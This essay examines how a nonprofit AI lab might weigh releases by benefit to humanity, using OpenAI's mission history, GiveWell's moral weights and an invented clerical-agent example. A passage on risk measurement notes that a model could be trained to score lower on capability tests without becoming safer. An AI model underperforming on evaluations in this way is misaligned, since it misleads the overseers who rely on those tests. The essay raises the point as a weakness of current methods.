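# How a nonprofit AI lab should judge its actions by their benefit to humanity

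## What the lab is trying to do and what it has to choose

A nonprofit AI lab studies or builds artificial intelligence and has no shareholders. Its directors must run it to serve a mission, usually a sentence or two about the public good, rather than to earn a return. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as such a lab in 2015 with a promise to benefit humanity, and other labs have made similar promises. A lab that takes its promise seriously still has to decide which research to do, which models to release and to whom, and which offers to turn down. Even people who support the promise disagree about how to make these decisions.

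### The mission and its wordings

When Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues launched OpenAI on 11 December 2015, they wrote that they wanted to advance digital intelligence in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money. The statement, reprinted in full in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), also committed them to spreading AI as broadly and evenly as safety allowed and to sharing any patents with the world. The founders clearly wanted more than their literal wording requires. "Most likely to benefit" concerns only the chance of doing good, so a lab could meet that standard with a string of small, harmless improvements and never attempt anything large. But the founders expected human-level AI to arrive one day, and they wanted a leading institution in place that would put a good outcome for everyone before its own interest.

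In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI restated its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. It would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to reach this outcome. Success therefore depends on what happens to humanity, whoever builds the system, and can in principle include deciding not to build something or helping a rival. The Charter promises to help a rival under certain conditions. OpenAI nonetheless claimed in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A lab could share the mission but reject this claim about how to achieve it.

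American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax form. Simon Willison, a software developer, compared OpenAI's forms for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026). He found that in 2018 OpenAI dropped a pledge to share its plans and capabilities openly, in 2021 it shortened "most likely to benefit" to "benefits", and in 2022 it added the word "safely". In OpenAI's 2023 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the mission was to build general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with the benefits spread as widely and evenly as possible. OpenAI cut this to the Charter's sentence about AGI and all of humanity in the 2024 return, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed in November 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, uses the same sentence on its website.

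Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had removed "safely" from its mission statement. In *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, he interpreted the deletion as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. Willison's comparison found "safely" only in the forms for 2022 and 2023, which contradicts the report by Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, that every earlier filing included the word. OpenAI had, however, written of "safe AI technology" from the start. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that its words and approach changed to serve the same goal.

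The new wording alone is weak evidence that OpenAI's aims had changed. OpenAI had used the same sentence in its Charter since 2018, and its list of achievements in the same 2024 form still referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". For someone who has to make decisions, the loss of the clause about wide and even distribution may matter more than the loss of "safely", because that clause was the closest OpenAI had come in its filings to a rule about who should gain.

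### A goal without a method

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, its research team took questions on Reddit, and Futurism published an edited selection. One user asked what the lab would do if openness and safety conflicted. Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, replied that the lab would put safety first if the two proved irreconcilable. He said the mission was the one goal the lab considered immutable and that "everything else is a tactic". He thought the best tactic for the time being was to be quite open, by publishing papers and code. He could imagine exceptions, such as writing proprietary code for a company as part of an important collaboration, but only rarely and where people outside that company would benefit exceptionally.

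Another user asked whether the lab would have an ethics committee or rely on its researchers' judgment. Sutskever, the research director, said that Altman and Elon Musk made up a seed committee, which the lab would build out over time, but he thought the goal was more important. He said the lab would "constantly re-evaluate the best strategy", which at the time was to publish papers and release code. If its researchers found something that made it easy to build a malicious system, he said, they would be extremely thoughtful about how to distribute the result.

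A lab that cannot foresee its own discoveries can reasonably treat every release policy as provisional. But it needs a standard for re-evaluating its strategy, and neither man said how the lab would measure the benefit of a paper or how much benefit would justify a given danger. Brockman's priority for safety comes closest to a rule, but it applies only after somebody has decided that the conflict can't be resolved.

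Ten years later, OpenAI had more principles but still had not said how to weigh them against each other. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, named five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) shows that he worries more openly about the concentration of power than the drafters of the Charter did. He grants that OpenAI may sometimes have to give up some empowerment for more resilience, but he does not say how much empowerment a given gain in resilience is worth. Ebrahim points out that the company's board has decided how to weigh the various interests since October 2025, when OpenAI split into a foundation and a company with a legal duty to consider the wider public. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote in September 2026 that the company would soon owe the public its first annual report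 on progress toward the mission. To write that report, the company will need some idea of what counts as progress.

### Other nonprofit labs

OpenAI is unusual because its nonprofit holds about a quarter of the shares in a very large business. Most nonprofit labs look more like research institutes. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014, aims to do AI research and engineering for the common good. EleutherAI, which started in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server, aims to keep the study of large AI models open to people outside a handful of companies. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 and wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that it exists "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives".

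LawZero says it is a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. It still depends on donors, including the Gates Foundation and funders concerned about human extinction. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio describes LawZero's work as a moral mission to develop AI as a global public good.

Some of these aims leave the lab more to decide than others. Openness is close to being EleutherAI's purpose, so a proposal to publish a model starts with a strong presumption in its favour. Brockman and Sutskever treated openness as a tactic, to keep or drop depending on its results. LawZero's mission would count from the outset against a researcher's proposal to publish something useful but dangerous. OpenAI's promise is the broadest of the four and so gives the least guidance, which makes it the hardest case.

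### What there is to choose between

Each of these labs regularly has to decide on candidate actions, meaning things it could do or decline to do. It can pursue a line of research or not. It can publish a method in full, publish only the findings that help others with safety, or publish nothing. Once it has a model, it can release it to everyone, sell access, or keep it private. It can also sign or refuse a contract with a government department, pause a project, lobby for a law, or fund other people's work.

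OpenAI gave examples in its tax form for 2024. It showed early results from Sora, a video-generating model, while experts on misinformation, hateful content and bias tested it. It offered o1-mini, a cheap reasoning model good at writing code, for free. It agreed with Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, to study how scientists could use AI safely in their labs. It published a way of training models directly on written safety rules, and it formed a committee to oversee the safety of its releases. OpenAI's foundation also gave about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times.

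OpenAI listed its 2024 actions as accomplishments on a tax form, without estimating how much anyone gained or lost from them. The form has no box for such an estimate. The effects of refusing to release something are even harder to estimate, because when a lab withholds a useful medical model, there is no record of the patients it might have helped.

### Why "benefit humanity" settles so little

A nonprofit lab has to make choices that are already settled for a company that exists to make money. The company's directors measure benefit in dollars, and the beneficiaries are the shareholders. They report over fixed periods, and each share earns the same dividend as others of its class. The directors know what they are trying to estimate, even if they misjudge an investment badly.

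Suppose instead that OpenAI's board had wanted to know whether the free release of o1-mini benefited humanity. Some programmers saved time, some students perhaps learned less than they would have by struggling on their own, and somebody may have used the model to write harmful software. To add up these effects, the board would have to choose a common unit, and money, health and satisfaction with life can give different answers. It would also have to decide whether "humanity" meant the people alive on the day of release or everyone who will ever live. Finally, it would have to decide how many years of effects to count, because a tool that saves work in its first year may weaken a profession over ten years.

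The lab also has to choose how benefits should be distributed. If "benefits all of humanity" means that every person must gain, hardly any release qualifies, because someone, such as a clerk or translator, will be worse off. If it means only that the total benefit must rise, large gains for people who already have plenty can make up for losses among people who have little. OpenAI's older phrase about wide and even distribution favoured equality but did not specify how much total benefit the lab should give up for it.

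The last gap would remain even if the board had filled all the others. An action's effect is the difference between what happens and what would have happened had the lab not acted. Nobody can observe the latter, which is called the counterfactual. A lab can sometimes estimate it by giving a tool to some schools or firms before others and comparing them, but a release to the whole world leaves no group without the tool to compare against.

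### An invented decision

The rest of the argument needs a unit, and one candidate is the WELLBY. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year, as rated by that person on a scale from 0 to 10. If ten people each rate their lives half a point higher for two years, they gain 10 WELLBYs in total.

A lab seldom knows what will follow from a release, so it also has to account for the probability of each outcome. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action with a 99% chance of gaining 10 WELLBYs and a 1% chance of losing 500 has an expected value of 9.9 minus 5, or 4.9 WELLBYs. This is an average, and the actual result will be either the gain of 10 or the loss of 500.

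A lab that releases a model with open weights publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and the lab can never recall the weights. In a staged release, the lab gives more users access over time, and stops or expands access depending on what it learns.

This case and all its numbers are invented. A nonprofit lab has trained an agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) that can do most clerical work, such as answering letters, filling in forms, keeping accounts and booking appointments. A serious accident with the agent would reduce wellbeing by 300 million WELLBYs, the same as if 100 million people each lost three points of life satisfaction for a year. The lab has four options.

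| Option | Benefit (WELLBYs) | Job losses (WELLBYs) | Chance of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open weights | 1,300,000 | 400,000 | 0.2% |
| B: access through the lab's servers | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 0.1% |
| C: access for vetted institutions only | 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.005% |
| D: withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under option B, 20 million users gain 0.05 points each for one year, for a total of one million WELLBYs. But 200,000 people lose their jobs and one point each for two years, a loss of 400,000 WELLBYs. Most of the users would not notice so small a gain, while the people who lose their jobs would feel their loss daily.

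Option A brings a larger benefit because anyone can adapt the agent to their own purposes, but twice the danger because the lab can no longer switch it off. Option C gives up nine-tenths of B's benefit and cuts the chance of an accident to one-twentieth of B's, a ratio that holds even if the estimate for B is wrong. Option D, in which the lab keeps the agent to itself, is the baseline, and the other rows show differences from it. For now, the figures also assume that no other lab would release a similar agent.

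The table has no column for surveillance. An agent that can read and sort a company's letters can also read every message its employees write, and a police force could use it on the records of a whole population. The lab expects some surveillance of this kind under every option except D, but has not put a value on it.

A lab that followed the 2015 wording literally would pick C. Surveillance aside, C has a 99.995% chance of a net gain, compared with 99.9% for B and 99.8% for A. Hardly anyone would find that a good reason to pick C, because the probability of a net gain doesn't show how large the gain is.

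People who have thought about such choices tend toward one of four views. Some would have the lab estimate the expected benefits and harms of every option, add them up and take the option with the highest total. Others would first rule out any option that breaks a fixed limit, which is a condition an action must meet however much benefit it would bring. A third group thinks the lab is not entitled to decide and that people outside it should. A fourth thinks nobody knows enough beforehand to choose well, so the lab should take small, reversible steps and learn from each one before taking the next.

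## The case for adding up expected benefits and harms

Suppose the lab in the example believes its estimates but withholds the clerical agent because its directors think it wrong to put numbers on people's lives. They have still made a trade, giving up a small gain for 20 million users to save 200,000 people's jobs and spare everyone a small risk of a serious accident. If only benefits and harms matter, withholding the agent is better than option B only when losing a job is at least 1.75 times as bad as the lab estimated, or the chance of an accident is above 0.2%, rather than the estimated 0.1%. The directors may be right about either, but they have taken a position without stating it, so nobody outside the lab can check it.

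The main argument for adding up expected benefits and harms is that a lab can't avoid weighing one person's gain against another's loss, so it should do so openly and consistently. This method also suits a promise to benefit humanity as a whole. If a point of life satisfaction counts the same for everyone, the lab can't overlook people merely because they live far away or have nobody to speak for them.

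In 2008, staff at GiveWell, an American nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, hoped to find the best programmes under several definitions of value and let donors choose among the definitions. By 2017 they were converting health and income into a single unit. GiveWell (2025) now argues that anyone who funds one programme rather than another ranks their outcomes, at least implicitly, and it publishes the weights it gives to different outcomes so that readers can dispute them.

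### The procedure

The lab first lists its options, including doing nothing and half-measures such as a delay, because it can't choose an option it hasn't considered. If the directors had considered only A and D, they would have published the agent's weights without noticing that they could halve the danger by keeping the agent on their own servers.

The lab then chooses the counterfactual with which it will compare every option. In the example, this is a world in which no similar agent appears. In their April 2026 literature review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found that some AI developers compare a new model's danger with human performance, some with their own previous model and others with a competitor's. They warn that a moving baseline can hide a growing danger. If ten releases in a row each add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly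 chance of an accident, each looks almost harmless next to the one before, but together they add 0.1 points. A lab can guard against this by also comparing each release with the state of the world on a fixed date.

Next, the lab estimates the effects on each group of people separately, because an average over everyone would hide who loses. It then converts these effects into WELLBYs and works out the option's expected value:

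*Expected value = sum over outcomes of [probability × sum over groups of (people × change × years)]*

The lab can estimate some of the probabilities from records of earlier releases. For a disaster that has never happened, it may have to ask experts for their best guess. Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored how much such guesses can help with advanced AI.

Finally, the lab changes its estimates one at a time to see which ones change the ranking. If doubling an estimate wouldn't change which action ranks first, the lab needn't spend months refining it.

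### Money, health or life satisfaction

Economists often use money as the common unit. They ask what people would pay for a benefit or accept to bear a harm. They can price a risk of death by comparing the wages of safer and more dangerous jobs, or by asking people directly. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, 10,000 workers receive $10 million for one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. GiveWell (2017) found that governments' figures of this kind often imply that a year of healthy life is worth two to three times as much as doubling someone's income for a year.

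But rich people can pay more than poor people for the same improvement. A lab that measured benefits in dollars would rank a tool that saves a lawyer an hour above one that saves a subsistence farmer a day. GiveWell largely avoids this by counting doublings of consumption. Doubling consumption costs $1 a day for someone who lives on $1 a day and $100 a day for someone who lives on $100, so a dollar counts a hundred times as much for the poorer person.

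Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or an equivalent longer period in worse health, such as two years at half of full health. QALYs would suit a lab deciding whether to release a model for diagnosing cancer. They are a poor measure for the clerical agent, because a clerk who loses her job but stays healthy loses no QALYs.

WELLBYs measure effects on income, health and work in a single unit. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2025) uses people's own reports of happiness and life satisfaction to compare doubling consumption with preventing the death of a child under five. These comparisons depend on people using the 0–10 scale in roughly the same way. Researchers also have to decide which point on the scale is no better than being dead. The death of someone who would have lived another 40 years at a satisfaction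 of 6 is a loss of 240 WELLBYs if that point is 0, but 160 if it is 2. People also can't report a loss they don't know about, so an employee whose manager secretly reads her messages may rate her life as highly as before.

WELLBYs still fit the example best, since the agent would mainly change people's work and daily lives. A lab with a medical model might do better to measure in QALYs and convert the few effects outside health into them.

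### How GiveWell sets its weights

GiveWell calls its conversion rates moral weights. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit, and preventing the loss of one year of healthy life to disability counts as 2.3. The value of preventing a death rises from 84 units for a newborn to 134 for a child aged five to nine, then falls to 12 for someone over 80.

GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* very roughly estimates what a $10,000 gift could do. It might double the consumption of 15 very poor people for a year if given as cash, correct clubfoot (a deformity present from birth) in eight children, or save two children from dying of malaria. GiveWell counts doubling one person's consumption for a year as 1 unit, preventing a lifetime of clubfoot as 30, and preventing the death of a child aged one to four as 127. By these weights, the cash is worth 15 units, the clubfoot treatment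 240, and the malaria medicine 254. The cash does far less good than either treatment, and the two treatments are too close to rank.

These weights come largely from people's opinions, and they changed when GiveWell asked different people. In early 2019, its staff valued preventing a child's death at 48 units and an adult's at 85. That year GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Relative to income, the respondents valued saving lives more than the staff did, and they valued young children's lives well above adults'. GiveWell raised both figures to 100 and later used a survey of about 70 of its largest donors to adjust them for age. At the old weight of 48, saving the two children from malaria would have counted as only 96 units, and clubfoot treatment would have scored much higher if its weight had stayed at 30.

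IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that a substantial share of respondents chose to save one more life no matter how many people would have received cash instead. Some might choose differently in reality. Others may have meant that no amount of money makes up for a death, and no conversion rate can express that belief. GiveWell has since funded more research to test better ways of asking, which it describes in *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*.

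In *Our approach to moral weights*, Founders Pledge, another adviser to donors, values a life against income in three ways and gives each equal weight. It adopts other funders' figures, defers to people in extreme poverty, and calculates how much happiness a life contains. Averaging stops any one method from deciding the result, but the choice of equal weights is itself a judgment.

GiveWell says that it is dissatisfied with its weights and that they lack a clear rationale. It expects that if it doubled the value it places on consumption, some programmes for raising incomes would pass its funding threshold. A lab would face the same difficulty with fewer surveys to draw on. It could at least publish its weights, as GiveWell does, along with a tool that lets readers enter their own.

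### The four options compared

The accident would cost 300 million WELLBYs, so a 0.1% chance of it costs 300,000 on average. The rest is subtraction.

| Option | Benefit | Job losses | Expected loss from accident | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open weights | 1,300,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| B: access through the lab's servers | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| C: access for vetted institutions only | 100,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 65,000 |
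| D: withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B tie, and both do much better than C. A lab that cared only about the total would be indifferent between publishing the weights and keeping them on its servers.

A small change in the chance of an accident would break the tie and could change which option is best. Suppose A's chance of an accident is always twice B's and C's is always one-twentieth of B's, but the lab is unsure of B's chance. If B's chance is below 0.1%, A is best. Between 0.1% and about 0.18%, B is best. At about 0.18%, B and C are each worth some 53,000 WELLBYs. C is best from there to about 0.53%, above which the lab should withhold the agent.

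Nobody can measure the probability of such an accident well enough to tell 0.1% from 0.18%. Even if the lab could release a thousand agents of this kind, each into a separate world, it would expect one accident at the lower probability and about two at the higher, a difference too small to show reliably which probability was right.

Other estimates matter too, but the lab could learn more about them. C ranks above B if a person who loses a job loses about 1.6 points of life satisfaction a year instead of 1, and researchers can ask people who have lost jobs. C also ranks above B if the average user gains less than about 0.037 points instead of 0.05. A trial could in principle detect a difference that small, but it would need roughly 370,000 people in each group if ratings vary between people by about two points. Sensitivity tests like these are a strong reason to do the calculation, because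 the lab learns from them that its disagreement is about the accident and that another month spent estimating the time saved on letters would be a poor use of its staff.

### Bostrom's assessment of openness

Few people have published a full assessment of this kind for a real lab policy, but there were two attempts to assess OpenAI's early plan to share its work. The blogger Scott Alexander published one, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), within a week of OpenAI's launch. He imagined a careful developer, Dr Good, who publishes her discoveries and then spends years testing them for safety, while a careless Dr Amoral downloads them and switches the system on. Openness might stop one company from gaining too much power, but Alexander thought competition and governments could deal with that danger if AI improved slowly. If it improved suddenly, the most careless developer would determine how soon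 it was switched on. He concluded that the benefits were too unclear to justify the risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, made a more systematic attempt in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He mostly used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He judged whether each effect was good or bad and roughly how much it mattered, but did not put a number on the overall value of openness.

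Bostrom began with the near future. Any number of people can use the same code at little extra cost, so publishing it spreads existing techniques, though only slightly faster because so much was already public. Over a longer period, a rule that forced every company to be open might reduce investment, since companies earn less from ideas they give away. But they have other reasons to do research, such as keeping their staff's skills up to date, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. A single lab that chose to be open would do less to weaken companies' incentives to invest. Bostrom knew of an economic model in which even voluntary openness drives out too much commercial research, but he thought it would probably speed up progress, especially in theoretical work.

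He expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the short and medium term. About 1.2 million people died on the roads each year, and AI-enabled vehicles might eventually prevent most of those deaths. He also cited a McKinsey estimate that AI-related technologies would be worth several trillion dollars a year by 2025.

Bostrom treated job losses as part of the long history of automation. Industrialisation at first imposed great burdens on many people but later made populations richer and healthier, so he estimated that economic gains would greatly outweigh any harm to workers. He suggested more social support if automation sped up. He did not use equity weights, which some economists use to give extra weight to losses suffered by the poor.

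He noted that face recognition and data mining could help oppressive governments find dissidents, but that better surveillance might also suppress crime and terrorism. He thought the good effects were perhaps at least as plausible as the bad ones and recommended that policymakers keep monitoring the issue. Two centuries of economic history supported his estimate for jobs, but for surveillance he had little more than the thought that the good and bad uses might cancel out, which has the same effect in a sum as entering zero.

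He was mainly interested in the more distant future, and in two problems in particular. One, which he called the control problem, was getting extremely advanced AI to do what its developers intended. The other, the political problem, was getting the people who commanded such systems to use them for the common good.

Openness could make the last stage of the race to build these systems much closer, because developers who share algorithms differ mainly in their computing power and data. Suppose a system needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind would lose its lead. With enough rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards. The same pressure would discourage any safety measure that made the system slower or less capable. Bostrom regarded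 this as an important harm of openness.

A closer race would also make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits for itself, and preventing that was one of Musk's reasons for founding OpenAI. But Bostrom worried that a world with many independent powers might fail to coordinate. If a future weapon was cheap to build and very hard to defend against, one reckless owner would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Still, he thought openness would let outside experts examine a lab's safety work. Developers can fool themselves more easily about their systems' safety than about their capabilities, because they get less objective feedback on safety.

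Bostrom's conclusion was mixed, and it depended on how much weight future generations get. Nearly 1% of the people alive die each year, so someone who puts existing people first has a strong reason to want advanced AI soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight cares more about avoiding extinction, so they worry more about the closer race. Bostrom returned to this choice in a 2026 model of timing. He favoured sharing safety techniques on either view, and he generally welcomed openness about a lab's goals and how it governs itself. Sharing news of a system's capabilities would help society prepare but might speed up the race. He thought publishing code and research was probably good at an early stage and potentially dangerous near the end.

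He suggested that a lab might start open and close later, and that if it could, its early openness was not a credible promise to share advanced AI. OpenAI's early openness did not bind it. In 2018, a year after his paper came out, OpenAI removed from its tax filings its pledge to share its plans and capabilities.

Bostrom also listed cyberattacks among the harms that might follow from AI, and Ziosi and colleagues now count sophisticated offensive cyber capabilities among the dangers that advanced systems already pose. That doesn't refute his judgment that the total effect would be good. Ziosi and colleagues also found that some developers judge a model's danger by comparing it with competitors' models, which is relevant to Bostrom's argument about races. Rivals can weaken one another's safety standards without sharing any code, so a lab that closes its research still faces the pressure he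 described.

His claim about the last months before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, remains a prediction.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Every estimate contains some error, so a lab that picks the option with the highest estimated benefit will tend to overestimate that option's benefit. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their calculations in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose four options are equally good, and the lab's estimates of them are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The highest of the four estimates will exceed the true value by 1.03 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the average excess rises to 1.54. If the standard deviation were 200,000 WELLBYs, the option chosen from four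 equal ones would on average turn out about 206,000 WELLBYs worse than the lab expected.

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raised the average disappointment from 0.22 standard deviations to 0.54. The lab would pick the best of these options 73% of the time. Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. A and B both depend on the same guess about the accident, so a mistake in that guess makes both look better or both look worse.

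In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains that the lab's error is expecting the chosen option to be as good as its estimate, though the choice itself may still be sound. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. But a lab is usually much less sure about a worldwide release than about a trial with a few institutions, and then the curse can affect the choice as well.

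Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some suspicion and pull it towards a prior, which is what the lab would have expected before it studied the option. The less reliable the estimate, the further the lab should pull it. For normally distributed errors, the lab keeps a fraction of the gap between the prior and the estimate equal to

*prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)*

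where each variance is the square of a standard deviation.

Suppose the lab believes that releases like this one have zero net benefit on average, with a standard deviation of 100,000 WELLBYs. Its estimates have standard errors of 400,000 for A, 200,000 for B and 20,000 for C. It then keeps about 6% of A's estimate, which falls from 300,000 to about 18,000; 20% of B's, which falls from 300,000 to 60,000; and 96% of C's, which falls from 65,000 to 62,500. C is now slightly ahead. The lab has reached a more cautious decision without a separate rule about caution, because it knows more about C.

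Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. If the lab had believed that the benefits of such releases vary with a standard deviation of 200,000, B's estimated benefit would have halved to 150,000, and B would have ranked well ahead. A charity that has compared hundreds of programmes has some basis for choosing between these priors, but a lab with a new kind of agent has very little.

Ben-Haim's alternative is to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that would still reach it under the largest error in the lab's estimates. If the minimum is 50,000 WELLBYs, C reaches it as long as B's chance of an accident is no higher than 0.2%, while B reaches it only up to about 0.18%, so C is slightly more robust. If the minimum is 100,000, C can't reach it even with no accident, and B becomes the most robust choice. Because the choice depends on the minimum, the lab has to justify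 the one it sets, though it no longer needs a prior.

### When the measure becomes the goal

Life satisfaction is slow and expensive to measure, so a lab will be tempted to track something easier, such as its number of users. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. For example, a lab might reward its staff for every new user and keep assuming that each user gains 0.05 points. The staff add reminders and make the agent harder to leave, and the number of users rises from 20 million to 30 million. The lab records a benefit of 1.5 million WELLBYs, but if the average gain has fallen to 0.02 points, the real benefit has dropped from one million to 600,000.

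Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, has warned more generally against maximising, because someone who pursues a single quantity as hard as possible tends to sacrifice whatever it leaves out, and nobody has a complete account of what is good. A lab that made a moderate effort to gain users might do little damage, but one that put user growth above everything else could end up exploiting its users' habits and misleading the public while its user numbers kept rising.

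Developers use similar substitutes when they measure danger. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies usually decide how much risk to accept by testing what a model can do, and connect the results only loosely to the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could therefore train a model to do worse on the tests without making it much safer.

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can accept all this and still want the lab to calculate. It could survey random samples of users and people who have lost work, avoid tying staff bonuses to the results, and ask someone independent to check the estimates. It could also refuse to sacrifice honesty or other things people value for small apparent gains. These precautions make the method safer, but they also give the total less influence over decisions. If the directors won't choose the option with the highest total when it requires deception, they need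 some principle besides maximising to decide when to reject it.

### Whether the method suits advanced AI

Ziosi and colleagues are harsher. They call cost-benefit analysis "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments" and say it deals poorly with effects on public goods and with harms that nobody can quantify. The clerical agent illustrates both complaints, since its ranking depends on the probability of an accident that has never happened and the table leaves out surveillance.

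The verdict deserves less weight than its place in a long review might suggest, because it is a single sentence based on a general 2019 standard for risk assessment rather than a study of AI decisions. According to the same passage, researchers have done little to test how well any of the usual decision methods work for advanced AI. These methods include scoring options on several criteria at once and robust decision making, a technique from climate planning in which analysts test each option against many possible futures.

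The alternatives also require many of the same judgments. To score the clerical agent on several criteria, the lab must decide how much a lost job matters compared with an hour saved. To test it against many futures, the lab must decide which futures to consider and what result would be acceptable in each. Ziosi and colleagues raise a related difficulty in combining economic losses, physical injuries and violations of rights into one judgment about a model. They ask whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A lab that adds everything up is assuming that it should not, because a large enough benefit can then make up for any harm.

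## The case for limits that no benefit can override

Ziosi and colleagues asked whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. People who believe in fixed limits say it should. They want the lab to discard every option that breaks a limit, however useful, and compare benefits only among the rest.

The best-known argument for such limits concerns irreversible harms. The average outcome of a gamble is a good guide for someone who faces many similar gambles and can offset losses on some with gains on others. A lab can recover from a failed product this way, but if an accident made people permanently lose control of an AI system, the lab would have no later chance to make up the loss.

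They also object that the victims never agreed to the risk. The clerical agent in the example has only 20 million users, so if the accident hurt 100 million people, at least 80 million of them would not be users. When the lab adds up benefits and harms, it lets the users' gains offset a danger to people who get nothing from the agent.

Pressure makes this worse, because a lab that wants to release something can usually find a reason to raise its estimate of the benefit. Suppose testers discover that option B's chance of an accident is 1%, ten times the original estimate. The expected loss rises to 3 million WELLBYs, three times B's estimated benefit. But if the directors assume that users will keep their gain for four years instead of one, the benefit rises to 4 million. After subtracting the expected accident loss and the job losses, B is worth 600,000 WELLBYs, twice as much as before. Nobody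 has lied, and nobody could disprove the assumption for years. If the directors had promised never to accept more than a 0.05% chance of an accident, they would have had to reject B regardless of its estimated benefit.

### Constraints, priorities and ceilings

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people's rights are side constraints, which strictly limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. Suppose the lab learns that a careless rival is about to publish a much more dangerous agent, and that the lab could stop the release only by breaking into the rival's computers. If the rival's agent would cause thousands of break-ins, someone who wanted as few break-ins as possible might approve. On Nozick's view, the lab still must not do it. He reasoned that people lead separate lives, so one person's gain doesn't make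 up for another's loss. He left open whether a constraint could give way to prevent a catastrophe.

Side constraints work well for things a lab does on purpose, because it can refuse entirely to deceive its users, to experiment on people without their consent, or to sell a tool for reading private messages. Such constraints work badly for risks, since almost everything a lab does carries some tiny chance of hurting someone. Nozick asked how likely a rights violation must be before imposing the risk is itself a violation, and doubted that a theory of natural rights could draw the line in a principled way. If any chance counts, the lab in the example must withhold the agent.

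John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), ranked principles instead. A society must secure equal basic liberties before it pursues economic gains, and it may not trade those liberties for gains. He called this ordering lexical because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. A lab could likewise rank its options by the chance of an accident and use benefits only to break ties. It would then choose D, with no chance of an accident, over C, with a 0.005% chance, even if C cured cancer. Rawls knew of this difficulty and wrote that the lower principles never come into play unless the higher ones set definite requirements that people can fully meet. Giving every adult a vote is a requirement that a society can fully meet, but a lab can't meet a requirement to make a release perfectly safe.

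The lab can solve this problem by replacing "as safe as possible" with a requirement it can meet, a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. It then chooses the action with the largest expected benefit among those whose chance of catastrophe is below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.05%, the lab must reject A and B, whose chances of an accident are 0.2% and 0.1%. It then picks C over D, because C is worth 65,000 WELLBYs and D nothing. It would pick C under any ceiling above 0.005% and no higher than 0.1%, so it needn't set the ceiling very precisely here. By the lab's own estimates, though, following the rule means giving up 235,000 WELLBYs, the difference between B and C after allowing for the chance of an accident.

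### The Preparedness Framework and Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the most fully documented limits at any lab with a nonprofit parent. It is the set of rules under which OpenAI tests new models for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model has Critical capability if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

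A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own safety leaders reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

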